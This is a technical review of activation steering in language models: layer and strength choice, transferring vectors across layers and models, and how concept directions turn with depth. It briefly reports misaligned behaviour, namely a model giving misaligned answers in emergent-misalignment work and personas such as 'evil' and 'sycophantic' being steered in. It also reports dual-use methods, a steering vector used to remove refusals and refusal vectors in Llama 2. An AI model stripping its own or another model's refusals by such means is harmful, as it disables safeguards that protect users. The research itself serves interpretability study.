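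They then tried a grid of layers and strengths on some of the concepts and tested the best setting on the rest. Between 71% and 100% of concepts passed, and every model did best when the vector was added at about 80% of its depth. The steering effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then fell, so the hand-picked strength was probably too high. The two experiments differed in other ways, so their pass rates are not strictly comparable.

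### How much strength a layer needs

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, calculated a separate strength for every layer and prompt. They trained a probe at each layer to recognise a concept, such as sarcasm or positive sentiment, and used the probe's direction as the steering vector, scaled to length 1. They then found the smallest push that would make the probe 99.99% confident that the concept was present, or reduce its confidence to 0.01%:

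α = (target score − current score) / |w|

The scores are the probe's confidence written as log-odds, and |w| is the length of its weight vector.

Across eight combinations of dataset and direction, the median strength was between about 4 and 12, but the largest was 249. The layer that needed the most strength was always between 22 and 26, the last layer steered. A sweep at a fixed strength of 10 would have been strong enough for many layers but far too weak for some late ones.

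The growth of the residual stream could explain much of this. If all activations at a layer were twice as large, a probe with half the weights would give the same answers, and the formula would give twice the strength. These figures also measure only the strength needed to get the intended output from the probe, and changing the model's behaviour may take more or less.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues approached the question through theory. They analysed a simplified model with no blocks after the injection, which turns the steered vector straight into token scores. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after texts that don't. Steering multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The probability p(z) then changes at the rate

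dp(z)/dα = p(z) · [ M(z) − average M ]

where the average weights each token by its current probability. As α rises, probability moves to tokens with a high M, so the average rises too. A token therefore gains only until the average overtakes its own M, and then it loses. Most tokens have a peak of this kind, and only those with the very highest M keep gaining. The probability of the whole target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. Meanwhile, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of α near zero, so even weak steering does some harm.

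In experiments on eleven language models, these predictions fitted worst at early layers. The tokens that dominated at high strength were less related to the concept there, and the S-shaped curve was less reliable. The paper says this is expected, since steering early layers is known to work less well. The blocks missing from the theory are probably another reason. A vector added near the end of a real model acts much as it does in the theory, but many blocks can still change the effect of one added at an early layer. The strengths that suit a late layer are therefore of little use in choosing strengths for an early one.

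### What counts as success

An answer-letter test can miss serious damage to the model's output. Raj's score divides the probability of the matching letter by the total for both letters. If steering left the matching letter with a probability of 0.0003 and the other with 0.0001, and nearly all the rest went to gibberish, the score would still be 0.75. The same setting would fail a test of free text. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit their multipliers for free text because larger ones made the answers worse. But they had chosen the layer with the letter test, so we can't tell from their sweep whether free text has a different best layer.

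Scoring by counting particular words probably favours late layers, because a vector added near the end can raise the logits of those words directly through the unembedding. The owl study and Wu and colleagues both scored this way, and both found late peaks. The count can also hide a loss of quality. With the vector made from owl prompts at layer 26, 67% of answers mentioned an owl at a strength of 46% of the residual stream's norm, and 66% did at 70%. But a language model that graded the answers without being given the condition rated 23% of the owl answers as degraded at the lower strength and 97% at the higher one. At the highest strength tested, the count fell because the text was often too broken to contain the word.

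Using a language model as a judge avoids fixed word lists, but the scores depend on the judge's instructions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues first told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the score jumped at low strengths because the judge accepted words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter prompt removed most of the jump. In a layer sweep, a lenient judge could likewise overrate a layer where the vector only makes the text gloomy.

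A probe is an even less reliable guide to what the model writes. Gao and colleagues reached their target probability in every case, but when they steered free text towards a sentiment, a judge rated that sentiment's strength at only 2.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.7 without steering.

The best layer may change again if the score includes damage to unrelated tasks. Panickssery and colleagues measured this damage with general-knowledge questions, but only at layer 14 of the 13B model. Steering moved the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to between 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the behaviour and the sign of the vector. Raj limited the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On new questions, 37.5% of the chosen settings still worked and stayed within a limit of one percentage point, and 72.7% did so with a limit of three points. But Raj applied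 the limits only after choosing the layer, so a neighbouring layer with a slightly weaker effect and much less damage could not be chosen.

### Making a sweep fair

A fair sweep needs several strengths at every layer, ideally enough to see the effect rise and then fall. It also needs a measure of text quality at the same settings, so that each layer can compete at its own best usable strength:

score of layer l = largest effect over all α that keep quality above a set minimum

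Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend much the same procedure for a single layer, which is to rule out strengths at which the output degenerates, then find the one that expresses the concept most strongly without losing more than a set amount of quality.

The third requirement is to add random vectors of equal norm at every layer, because layers may differ in how easily any disturbance changes the score. Random vectors don't rule out every other explanation. Raj also tested vectors computed after shuffling the examples' labels, and vectors matched by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated text. The behaviour vectors clearly outperformed both.

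The owl sweep tested five vectors at three strengths and 28 layers, which required 126,000 answers, and the researchers graded quality by hand-written categories at only a couple of layers. Raj's two-stage search takes less computing, but it can miss a distant layer that needs a strength of 2. Raj's retest therefore supports layer 13 over its neighbours for most behaviours in Llama 2 7B, but it can't rule out a better layer elsewhere in the network.

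## Adding a vector at a layer other than the one it came from

Even with well-chosen strengths, a same-layer sweep changes both the layer a vector comes from and the layer where it is added. To separate their effects, a researcher can extract a vector at each layer and add each vector at every layer in turn. The results fill the grid of effects E(e, i) described earlier, with a row for each extraction layer e and a column for each injection layer i, whereas a same-layer sweep fills only the diagonal.

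### Reading the grid

Results for each pair of layers can be shown in a grid, with extraction layers as rows and injection layers as columns. If every layer had its own direction for a concept, steering would work only when the two layers were close together, and the successes would form a stripe along the diagonal. If only the injection layer mattered, the successes would fill whole columns; for example, any vector for the concept would work at layer 12 and none would work at layer 25. If only the extraction layer mattered, they would fill whole rows, because a good vector would work at any injection layer.

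Strong effects could also plausibly form a triangle, filling the half of the grid where the injection layer i is no larger than the extraction layer e. Skip connections can carry a vector forward from an earlier layer to its extraction layer, but they can't carry it back from a later one.

A real grid will probably mix these patterns. In the invented example from the discussion of same-layer sweeps, the effect was the quality of the vector multiplied by how well later layers use it. Such a grid has strong rows and strong columns, but nothing special happens on the diagonal. Four cells are enough to check for this:

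E(10, 10) · E(20, 20) = E(10, 20) · E(20, 10)

With the numbers from that example, both sides equal 0.036. If the left side is clearly larger in a real model, vectors work better at their own layers than we would expect from vector quality and layer responsiveness alone. That would be evidence for layer-specific directions, as long as the strengths are comparable and none of the effects has reached its maximum.

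### Layer-13 vectors in Llama 2 Chat

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Panickssery and colleagues took behaviour vectors from a single layer of Llama 2 Chat and added them at earlier and later layers. They used layer 13, the best layer in their sweep of the 7B model. The vectors still worked at other layers, and at some earlier ones they worked better than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17, a little over halfway through the model.

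Because the vectors also worked at layers other than 13, they took the direction to be a general representation of the behaviour that isn't specific to one layer. To explain the drop, they suggested that by about layer 17 the model may already have used the abstract information for further processing, so changing it no longer has the same effect.

The success at earlier layers is weak evidence that the direction is general across layers, because a vector added there is carried forward to layer 13 anyway. In the 7B model, activations for refusal and non-refusal did not separate until layer 10, so if a refusal vector from layer 13 works when added before layer 10, it probably does so by affecting later layers. Success at layers 14 to 16 is better evidence, though from only three layers, because a vector added there cannot reach layer 13.

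### Why the effect drops around layer 17

The effect of a steering vector has a direct part, αv, and a response part, which comes from the remaining blocks. For one vector at one strength, the direct part is the same wherever the vector is added, so differences within a row of the grid must come from the response part, apart from small effects of the final normalisation. The layer-13 vector therefore stops working because the remaining blocks respond to it less, or in a less useful way.

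In a two-choice test, the response part probably accounts for nearly all of the effect. The answer that matches the behaviour is A on some questions and B on others. The direct part changes each letter's score by about the same amount on every question, so its gains and losses roughly cancel across the test. To favour the matching letter on every question, later blocks have to combine the vector with the content of the options. A vector for the behaviour should therefore fail if it is added after those blocks, however well it fits the local direction.

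This hypothesis is a more specific version of what Panickssery and colleagues suggested. It predicts that a vector added at a late layer should do badly whichever layer it came from, so a vector from layer 20 should do badly even at layer 20. Their same-layer sweep fits this prediction, since the effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours even though every later layer had its own vector.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a similar drop with another kind of vector. They gave models lists of examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, and identified the attention heads that did most to convey the task. In GPT-J, which has 28 blocks, they used ten heads, mostly in early-middle layers. They called the sum of these heads' average outputs a function vector. They added this fixed vector at each layer in turn, which is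 close to testing one row of the grid, except that the vector comes from several layers.

At layer 9 of GPT-J, the function vectors raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples in the prompt. At layer 26 of Llama 2 70B, which has 80 blocks, they raised it from 8.2% to 83.8%. The effect fell sharply at late layers across tasks, model families and model sizes. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers nonlinear computations in later layers rather than acting linearly. As with answer letters, the direct part of the effect can't supply the right antonym, because the antonym is different for every word.

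Under this interpretation, a vector added at a late layer fails because it is too late to trigger anything, while under the Llama 2 interpretation, it fails because the model has already used the information. The two interpretations are hard to distinguish because in both cases the important blocks have already run.

A shortage of remaining blocks is a poorer explanation. A vector added after layer 17 of the 7B model still has 14 blocks ahead of it, while the owl vectors discussed earlier worked best at layer 26 of a 28-layer model, where few blocks remain. Those vectors only had to make the same few words more likely in every trial, which the direct part can do. Which blocks remain, and what they must do in the test, seems to matter more than how many there are.

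Another possible cause is that a vector of fixed length is a smaller push, relative to the stream, at later layers. This could well explain why some earlier layers did better, but it explains the steep drop less well. If the stream in Llama 2 grew by 4.5% per layer, as it does in much of GPT-2-XL, the relative push at layer 17 would still be 84% of its size at layer 13, and the relative push at layer 8 would be about 25% larger than at layer 13. A steep drop would require the stream to grow much faster, or the later blocks to stop responding when the relative push falls below some threshold in this range.

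Testing a vector from only one source layer doesn't show whether it fails at other layers because steering is weak there or because the relevant direction has changed. If a layer-20 vector steered well at layers 17 to 22 at the same relative strength, that would show those layers can still influence the behaviour, and that the layer-13 vector failed there because its direction no longer fitted. If the layer-20 vector also failed, the injection layers would be the more likely cause.

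Some indirect evidence suggests that a single direction can matter at several layers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work on a model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Removing a direction taken from layer 24 reduced this to 4% when done only at that layer, and to 0.25% when done at every layer.

### The projection prediction

How much of its effect should we expect a vector to keep when it moves? The simplest prediction uses only the angle between the moved vector and the local one. Let v be the vector from layer e, and let u be the concept's own direction at layer i, scaled to length 1. We can split v into a part along u and a remainder w that is perpendicular to u:

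v = |v| · cos(v, u) · u + w

Now assume that layer i responds only to the part along u, that the effect is proportional to the length of that part, and that all layers are equally responsive. The effect then falls in proportion to the cosine similarity:

E(e, i) = cos(v, u) · E(e, e)

A vector 30 degrees off would keep 87% of its effect, one 60 degrees off would keep half, and a perpendicular one would have no effect. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, moving a vector to another layer could never increase its effect. But the layer-13 vectors had a larger effect at some earlier layers than at layer 13, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

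The easiest one to give up is that all layers are equally responsive. If g(i) is the effect per unit of length along the local direction at layer i, the prediction becomes

E(e, i) = g(i) · |v| · cos(v, u)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directions at layers 13 and 9 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and that the layer-13 vector works 1.2 times as well at layer 9 as at layer 13. Then g(9) must be twice g(13), because 1.2 / 0.6 = 2. That is quite possible, because the same vector is larger relative to the activations at layer 9 and passes through more blocks afterward. But if g can take any value at each layer, the formula can fit almost any row.

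To test the formula, a researcher would also have to add the local vector at layer i, scaled to the same length as the moved one. Then g(i) cancels:

effect of the moved vector / effect of the local vector = cos(v, u)

The Llama 2 results don't allow this comparison, because in the same-layer sweep each layer's vector had its own natural length.

The assumption that w has no effect seems roughly right within a single layer. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered models with directions at various angles to a concept's vector. Gangloff then ran the steered text back through each model and measured how far the activations had moved along the concept vector. About 90% of the effect remained at 30 degrees, and it fell to half between 45 and 60 degrees. If w had no effect, 87% would remain at 30 degrees and half at 60. The agreement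 is good, although this measure can rise without any visible change in the text's topic.

When we add a layer-13 vector at layer 9, w contains whatever is specific to layer 13, so it isn't an arbitrary direction. The skip connections carry w forward to layer 13. We should therefore expect the prediction to underestimate the effect of vectors added at a layer earlier than the one they came from.

The prediction is more likely to hold for moves to a later layer, but the drop around layer 17 looks too steep to fit it. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from nearby layers are more similar than vectors from distant ones, and that the similarity declines more slowly in the second half of the model. If the vector's direction changes this gradually, the drop should be gradual too.

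*Small Vectors, Big Effects* examined vectors trained separately at each layer to improve mathematical reasoning, and they worked about equally well at many layers. But by the time the change caused by an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to that layer's own vector. This is another reason to doubt that only the part of the change along the local vector matters, because the early vector should then have had almost no effect from that layer on.

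### Moving a vector with a linear map

So far, moving a vector to another layer has meant copying it unchanged, but a researcher could also transform it first. If concept directions change between layers in much the same way for all concepts, a researcher could learn the transformation from some concepts and apply it to others. The transformation is usually a linear map, a matrix M that takes the vector v to Mv. Copying is the special case where M is the identity matrix.

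Gangloff tested this on vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group", "ring" and "metric space". A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. Gangloff averaged the activations at the last token of these texts and subtracted the average for all concepts. The experiment covered four models, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. For a pair of layers, Gangloff fitted a map on 75% of the concepts, allowing it to rotate or reflect their vectors but not to stretch them. The mapped vectors for the remaining 25% then had these cosine similarities with the true vectors at the second layer:

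| Distance between the layers | Copied vector | Mapped vector |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent layers | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four layers apart | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

Mapped vectors were closer to the true direction than copied vectors in all four models. Over four layers, a copied vector is off by about 38 to 55 degrees and a mapped one by about 24 to 38. If the projection prediction held, a copied vector would keep 58–79% of the local vector's effect and a mapped one would keep 79–91%.

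These similarities may be somewhat too high. Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so any peculiarity of the texts for "ring" affects the vectors at both layers, and the map can transfer it along with the concept. This could matter a good deal, because the reliability of the vectors between two halves of the texts was only about 0.70 in the middle layers. Computing the vectors at the two layers from different texts would be safer. Four layers is also a short distance, about 14% of the depth of a 28-layer model and 6% of a 64-layer one. Vectors made from random sets of texts turned between layers about as much as the real ones, which suggests that the map describes how the stream changes in general.

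Gangloff did not report steering with the mapped vectors, so we don't know whether the better match improves steering. These concepts would also be a poor test, because even the original vectors hardly changed the text, and a mapped vector could match one perfectly and still have no visible effect. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", a judge model rated the steered and unsteered answers as equally related to the concept in 95–98% of comparisons.

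Mapped vectors can steer when they move between models. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, took vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and used them at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted an affine map, a linear map plus a constant offset, on the two models' activations for ten million tokens of text:

h(9B) ≈ A · h(2B) + p

Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one, so the vectors' relative depth changed a lot even though the layer number stayed the same.

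A mapped vector for removing refusals worked about as well as one computed in the larger model, judging by 15 answers at each strength. The researchers also steered the 9B model with a mapped vector and with one computed in that model, using 13 of the multiple-choice datasets from the reliability study by Tan and colleagues. The average correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the datasets.

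The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same model answered the same questions both times, so at low strengths the scores would agree even if the mapped vector had no effect. The refusal test is more direct, though small. The experiment also can't show whether mapping a vector works better than copying it, since a 2B vector has 2,304 entries and a 9B vector has 3,584, which makes copying impossible.

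There is also a problem with the offset. Because a steering vector of this kind is a difference of means, p should cancel:

(A·h₁ + p) − (A·h₂ + p) = A · (h₁ − h₂)

The mapped steering vector should therefore be Av. Bello and colleagues give it as Av + p, which adds the same extra vector for every behaviour.

The right formula also depends on what the vector is for. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits separate maps from model A to model B and from B to A. A steering vector moves with the map from A to B. A probe direction w, which turns an activation into a score, needs the map from B to A. To use a probe from A on an activation of B, we first translate the activation into A's space and then apply the probe:

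w · (M h + b) = (Mᵀ w) · h + a constant

Here M and b are the matrix and offset of the map from B to A, so the direction to use in B is Mᵀw. The two rules give the same vector if the map only rotates or reflects and its inverse is used to go from A to B, but they can differ for other maps. The same reasoning applies to two layers of one model. A difference-of-means vector can be used for both steering and probing, so moving it by the wrong rule could make a direction that is usable at another layer seem to work only at its own.

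It is also possible to derive a map from the network itself. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) gives a formula that moves a vector to a later layer through the linear parts of the blocks in between. To move it to an earlier layer, the formula uses the pseudo-inverse, which works backwards to the smallest earlier vector that best reproduces the original at its own layer. If J_k is the matrix that approximates how block k's update responds to a small change, the full linear map from layer p to a later layer s is

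(I + J(s−1)) · … · (I + J(p+1)) · (I + J(p))

Copying keeps only the I terms, the skip connections, and leaves out every response.

A map of this kind estimates what an injected vector has become by layer s, while Gangloff's map estimates the model's own vector for the concept at that layer. The nearly perpendicular vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* show that the two can differ greatly, at least for trained vectors.

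### How much of the grid is filled

Recent work on transferring steering vectors has mostly varied something other than the layer. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tests early, middle and late layers in models that produce both images and text. But it always adds a transferred vector at the layers the vector came from, so it doesn't test the effect of adding a vector at a different layer.

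The nearest thing to a complete grid comes from experiments that replace the whole residual stream vector at a token. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general method for taking the vector from one layer, optionally transforming it, and substituting it at some layer of another run, which can use a different prompt or even a different model. In one test, the researchers varied both layers, using an affine map between two models of the same family. Replacement worked best at early layers, and results were consistently better along the diagonal. This looks like a mixture of the column and stripe patterns, but it may not carry over to steering, because replacement deletes the original vector, while steering adds to it.

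| Source | What moves | Where it goes | How it moves | Tested by steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Layer-13 vectors | Other layers of the same model | Copied | Yes |
| Todd and colleagues | Sum of attention-head outputs | Each layer of the same model | Copied | Yes |
| Gangloff | Concept vectors | Nearby layers of the same model | Linear map | No |
| Bello and colleagues | Layer-20 vectors | Layer 20 of a larger model | Affine map | Yes |
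| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Whole stream vectors | Many layers of a related model | Affine map | No, they replaced the stream |

Filling in the whole grid would take much less compute than the owl sweep, because each run needs only one predicted token. For a 32-layer model, testing every combination of source layer and addition layer on 50 two-choice questions, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, takes 32 × 32 × 2 × 50 = 102,400 runs per behaviour. Three extra rows, for vectors from layers 8, 20 and 26, would take only 9,600 runs at one strength and would probably be enough to show whether the drop around layer 17 is specific to the layer-13 vectors.

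## How a concept's direction changes from layer to layer

A steering vector made at layer 13 should work nearly as well at layer 20 if the model's direction for the concept is nearly the same at both layers. Researchers compare the directions by making a vector at every layer and computing the cosine similarity of each pair. Their results differ considerably, partly because they make the vectors differently and partly because noise can raise or lower the similarity.

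### How a direction can turn

A difference-of-means vector grows by the same running sum as the residual stream. Let v(k) be the average stream entering block k on examples that show the concept, minus the average on examples that don't. Each block adds its update to the stream, so

v(k+1) = v(k) + d(k)

where d(k) is the block's average update on the first set of examples minus its average update on the second. The direction turns only if d(k) has a part perpendicular to v(k). If d(k) is entirely perpendicular, a cosine similarity of 0.89 between neighbouring layers means that d(k) is about half as long as v(k).

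The similarity between distant layers can therefore be low even if the model hasn't erased the earlier direction. Suppose ten blocks in a row each add a difference of this relative size, perpendicular to everything before it. The vector gets about 12% longer at each block and ends up 3.2 times its original length. The original vector is still in the sum at full length, but its cosine similarity with the total has fallen to 1/3.2, or 0.31. Real vectors can grow this fast; the owl shift in Qwen2.5 7B, described earlier, grew by about 17% per layer between layers 8 and 24. Blocks may also remove old parts of the vector, and we can't tell from the cosine alone whether they have.

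### How quickly similarity falls

In Llama 2 Chat, a behaviour's vectors become less similar as the distance between their layers grows, but more slowly in the second half of the model. This comparison by Panickssery and colleagues doesn't separate real changes in direction from noise. Noise makes vectors less similar even if the underlying direction is constant, and the early vectors may contain little of the behaviour.

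*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compared risk-taking vectors across layers in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It made the vectors in nine ways, some from instructions to take or avoid risks, some from the model's own choices in a gambling task, and others from descriptions of people. Vectors made the same way had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 when their layers were two apart, and close to chance when their layers were eight apart. In 4,096 dimensions, chance is about 0.01 if the sign is ignored. The exception was a persona direction, which stayed much more similar across layers.

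Gangloff's vectors for mathematical concepts changed direction more slowly from layer to layer. The similarity between adjacent layers was about 0.88 to 0.90, though it ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 for the held-out concepts used to test linear maps.

How far apart do such small turns take two layers? It depends on whether successive turns are related. Let u(k) be the direction at layer k, scaled to length 1, and let c be the similarity between neighbours. Then

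u(k+1) = c · u(k) + √(1 − c²) · n(k)

where n(k) is the perpendicular direction in which the vector turns. If each n(k) is unrelated to the earlier ones, it contributes nothing on average to the similarity with the starting direction. The similarity is then multiplied by c at every layer, and after m layers it is c to the power m. If the vector keeps turning in the same plane, the angles add up instead. And if the true direction is fixed and each layer's vector merely scatters around it, distance makes no difference. For c = 0.89, these assumptions give:

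| Layers apart | Scatter around a fixed direction | Independent turns | Steady turn in one plane |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The results of both studies fit fairly well with a concept's direction turning independently at each layer. For the mathematical concepts, cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.96 between neighbouring layers would then give 0.57 to 0.85 at four layers apart, and the measured range was 0.58 to 0.79. For the risk vectors, a similarity of 0.5 at two layers apart would give 0.06 at eight, which is close to the measured value. A steady turn in one plane would give −0.5 at eight layers apart, and scatter around a fixed direction would give 0.5.

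So most blocks seem to turn these directions in a new way, without continuing or undoing the previous block's turn. Under this model, even a small turn at each layer matters over the distances people use in steering. After ten layers, just under a third of a 32-block network, a copied vector would have a similarity of only 0.31 with the local one.

### Drift that all directions share

Gangloff's pseudo-concept vectors, which were made from random sets of texts, changed direction about as much as the vectors for mathematical concepts, so the change has little to do with mathematics. The values of 0.88 to 0.90 therefore aren't evidence that a particular concept is unusually stable or unstable.

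The relations between the concepts hardly changed. If we compute the cosine similarity of every pair of concepts, such as "group" and "ring", at two different layers, the two sets of similarities correlate at 0.98 to 0.99. This holds from about a quarter of the way through the model to the second-to-last layer.

Both results can be true because a rotation of the whole space changes every direction but preserves the angles between them. If R is such a rotation,

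cos(Rv, Rw) = cos(v, w)

for any two concepts v and w, while cos(Rv, v) can be low. In the same way, turning a town map by 27 degrees gives every road a new bearing but leaves the junctions as they were. The linear maps discussed earlier fit this picture, since a map fitted on some concepts also worked for others.

*Representational Control* reports a similar pattern. It compared vectors from different methods within each layer and examined what explained the variation in their similarity. The kinds of method being compared explained 60% of the variation, while the depth of the layer explained only 4.5%. Each method's direction changed a lot from layer to layer, but the similarities between methods stayed much the same.

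The stability of the mathematical relations is less impressive than the 0.99 figure suggests, because every layer processed the same texts. When Gangloff repeated the analysis with simple word statistics instead of activations, the statistics captured how closely the concepts are related at least as well as the model's vectors did. After Gangloff removed what the statistics could explain, the vectors no longer reflected those relationships. The stable relations may therefore show mainly that information about a text's vocabulary persists through the model's layers.

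Shared drift still affects steering. Layer 20 processes its input in its own coordinates, so a vector copied from another layer is just as badly aligned whether every concept's direction has changed or only this one's. One map can correct shared drift for all concepts, but concept-specific drift requires a new vector for each concept at each layer.

The drift also seems to bring concept vectors closer to the directions for the concepts' names. For each concept, Gangloff estimated the direction that most increases the score of the concept's name, then tested whether the concept vector was closer to that direction than to those for the names of 11 other concepts. In a 64-block Qwen model, it was closer for 56% of emotions at layer 20 and 87% at layer 60. For mathematical concepts with technical names, the share rose from 6%, slightly below chance, to 64%. The name directions also change with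 depth, so we can't say how much of the convergence comes from changes in the concept vectors.

### Concept allocation zones

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) is the widest survey of how concept directions change from layer to layer. It covers 17 concepts, including sarcasm, certainty and deception, in 29 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. Henry used 250 pairs of short passages for nearly every concept, with one passage in each pair expressing the concept and the other not, and computed a difference-of-means vector from the last token at every layer.

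Henry divides the depth of each model into what a companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), calls concept allocation zones. They come from a separation score:

S(l) = distance between the two class averages at layer l / typical spread within a class

This score often has several peaks when plotted against depth. A zone is the stretch of layers around one peak, bounded by the low points on either side. The zones cover the whole network, and a stretch needs no minimum score to count as one, so the existence of a zone doesn't show that the model has a separate stage for the concept. Concepts had 2.21 zones per model on average.

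Henry then compared the direction at the first layer of each zone with the direction at its last layer, ignoring the sign. The mean similarity over 493 combinations of model and concept was 0.285. Similarity was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. The direction turned in every model, with mean similarity ranging from 0.103 in GPT-2 small to 0.489 in Qwen2.5 3B.

To find out how much of this was noise, Henry split the pairs for each concept in half, made a vector from each half at the same layer, and compared the two. Across seven models, the vectors agreed at 0.970 on average, far above 0.285. The comparison is imperfect because Henry measured the 0.970 at the layer where the concept separates best, and vectors at the start of a zone are probably noisier.

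We can estimate how much noisier they would have to be. If two independently made vectors have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, meaning the agreement between halves at each layer, noise reduces their similarity to roughly

observed similarity = true similarity × √(r₁ · r₂)

If the direction stayed constant and noise alone lowered the measured similarity to 0.285, the halves at the first layer of the zone would have to agree at only about 0.08. This could happen near the bottom of a network, before the concept is separable, but it seems unlikely in zones that start in the middle, so most of the turning is probably real.

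The figure of 0.285 depends on how Henry drew the zones. Longer zones give directions more room to turn, so they have lower similarities (the correlation between length and similarity is −0.53). The largest turn between two neighbouring layers depends much less on zone length. On average, it corresponds to a similarity of 0.62, or about 52 degrees, so a typical zone contains at least one large turn.

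Henry calls the direction at the end of a zone "settled" and the next layer the handoff layer. The direction isn't especially steady between these two layers. For the 598 zones that end before the last layer, the similarity between the two directions averaged 0.828. If later steps were independent and of the same size, similarity to the settled direction would fall to 0.47 after four layers. The other 493 zones end at the last layer, where the calculation compares a vector with itself and gives exactly 1. Henry did not measure whether settled directions last until the end of the network.

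If directions settle, the handoff layer ought to be a good place to intervene. Henry tested this by removing the concept's direction from the stream, which is the opposite of adding it:

h ← h − (h · u) u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1. The score was how much less the two classes differed at the final layer. Removing the concept's direction at the handoff layer reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, in the cases where it reduced it at all. Removing a random direction reduced it by only 0.07%, so the vectors clearly carry the difference between the classes.

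Removal at the handoff layers also worked better than removal at the peaks of the separation score in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). But a handoff layer is almost always deeper than the corresponding peak, and later removal leaves fewer blocks to rebuild the difference. Henry therefore compared each handoff layer with another layer at a similar depth. The handoff layers then did better in only 263 cases (53.3%), indistinguishable from chance. They had done better in 94.5% of cases under a cruder control, but it compared removal at several layers with removal at just one.

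The matched control is imperfect because many zones run to the last layer, which leaves no later layer for comparison, so in 453 cases at least one matched layer had to come from inside a zone. Even so, there is no good evidence that settling matters apart from depth. The handoff layer is also hard to locate. In a separate test, the two halves of the examples gave the same handoff layer in only 55.2% of cases.

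### A sharp turn at one attention layer

Directions for personas follow a different pattern. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless) in the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted each model to adopt a persona or behave neutrally, asked it questions, and averaged the activations over every token of its answers.

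For all six personas, the direction in the residual stream changed gradually at first, then turned sharply after a single attention step, at layer 20 in Qwen (about 71% of the way through) and layer 14 in Llama (about 44%). After that, it stayed stable to the final layer. Activations on ordinary text changed differently, which suggests that the turn isn't just part of a drift shared by all activations. Vectors made from randomly grouped answers, like the pseudo-concepts, would have been a closer control.

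Izawa and colleagues also made vectors from the outputs of individual attention and MLP steps, before the model adds them to the stream. In the earlier layers, the vectors from neighbouring attention and MLP steps tended to point in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled each other. After the turn, they were mostly perpendicular.

They then steered each output separately, using its own vector, at a strength of 2.5 and with neutral prompts. The persona became much stronger only at the attention steps where the direction had turned. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, which responded at layer 19. Steering the MLP outputs had little effect at any layer. Within the two attention steps, three heads in each model made most of the contribution: 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and 24, 30 and 32 in Llama.

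The sharp turn and the strong steering effect may occur together because both depend on the length of the difference that an attention step adds. To turn a direction sharply, that difference has to be long compared with the existing vector. The steering formula multiplies the same difference by 2.5, so the step that causes the turn probably also gets the largest steering vector. Giving every vector the same length would show whether layers 20 and 14 respond unusually strongly or just had longer vectors. The test does show that these attention outputs can carry enough of the persona to change the answers.

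The stability of these directions in later layers fits the exception in *Representational Control*, whose persona method also averages over the model's own answers. Most of its other methods use a single token at the end of the prompt, and Henry used the last token of a passage. Averaging over an answer may remove what is specific to predicting one next word and leave a component that changes less with depth. But personas may also be more stable than other concepts however the vector is made. To find out, a researcher would have to make an averaged vector and a single-token vector for the same concept in the same model.

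### How cosine similarity misleads

Most studies use the same texts to make the vectors at different layers. The vectors then share noise from the peculiarities of those texts, which can raise their similarity. If a researcher uses different texts at each layer, the noise is independent and lowers the similarity.

In Gangloff's results, the agreement between vectors computed from two halves of the texts at a single layer is about 0.70, well below the 0.88 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers. Some of the gap arises because each half contains fewer texts. The standard correction for this raises 0.70 to about 0.82, which is still lower than the agreement between layers. The vectors at neighbouring layers must therefore share something besides the concept, as the drift of the pseudo-concepts also suggests.

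The number of examples needed varies a lot between models. Henry reports a formula for the expected similarity of two independent vectors, each made from n pairs:

similarity = 1 / (1 + c/n)

The constant c compares the spread of the examples with the strength of the concept. It was about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma 2 2B. Reaching a similarity of 0.95 takes 19c pairs, which is about 63 for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma. Splitting Henry's 250 pairs into halves of 125 gave Gemma vectors with a similarity of only 0.760. A drop in similarity between layers could therefore be mostly noise in Gemma, even if the same drop in GPT-2 would be good evidence that the concept's direction had turned.

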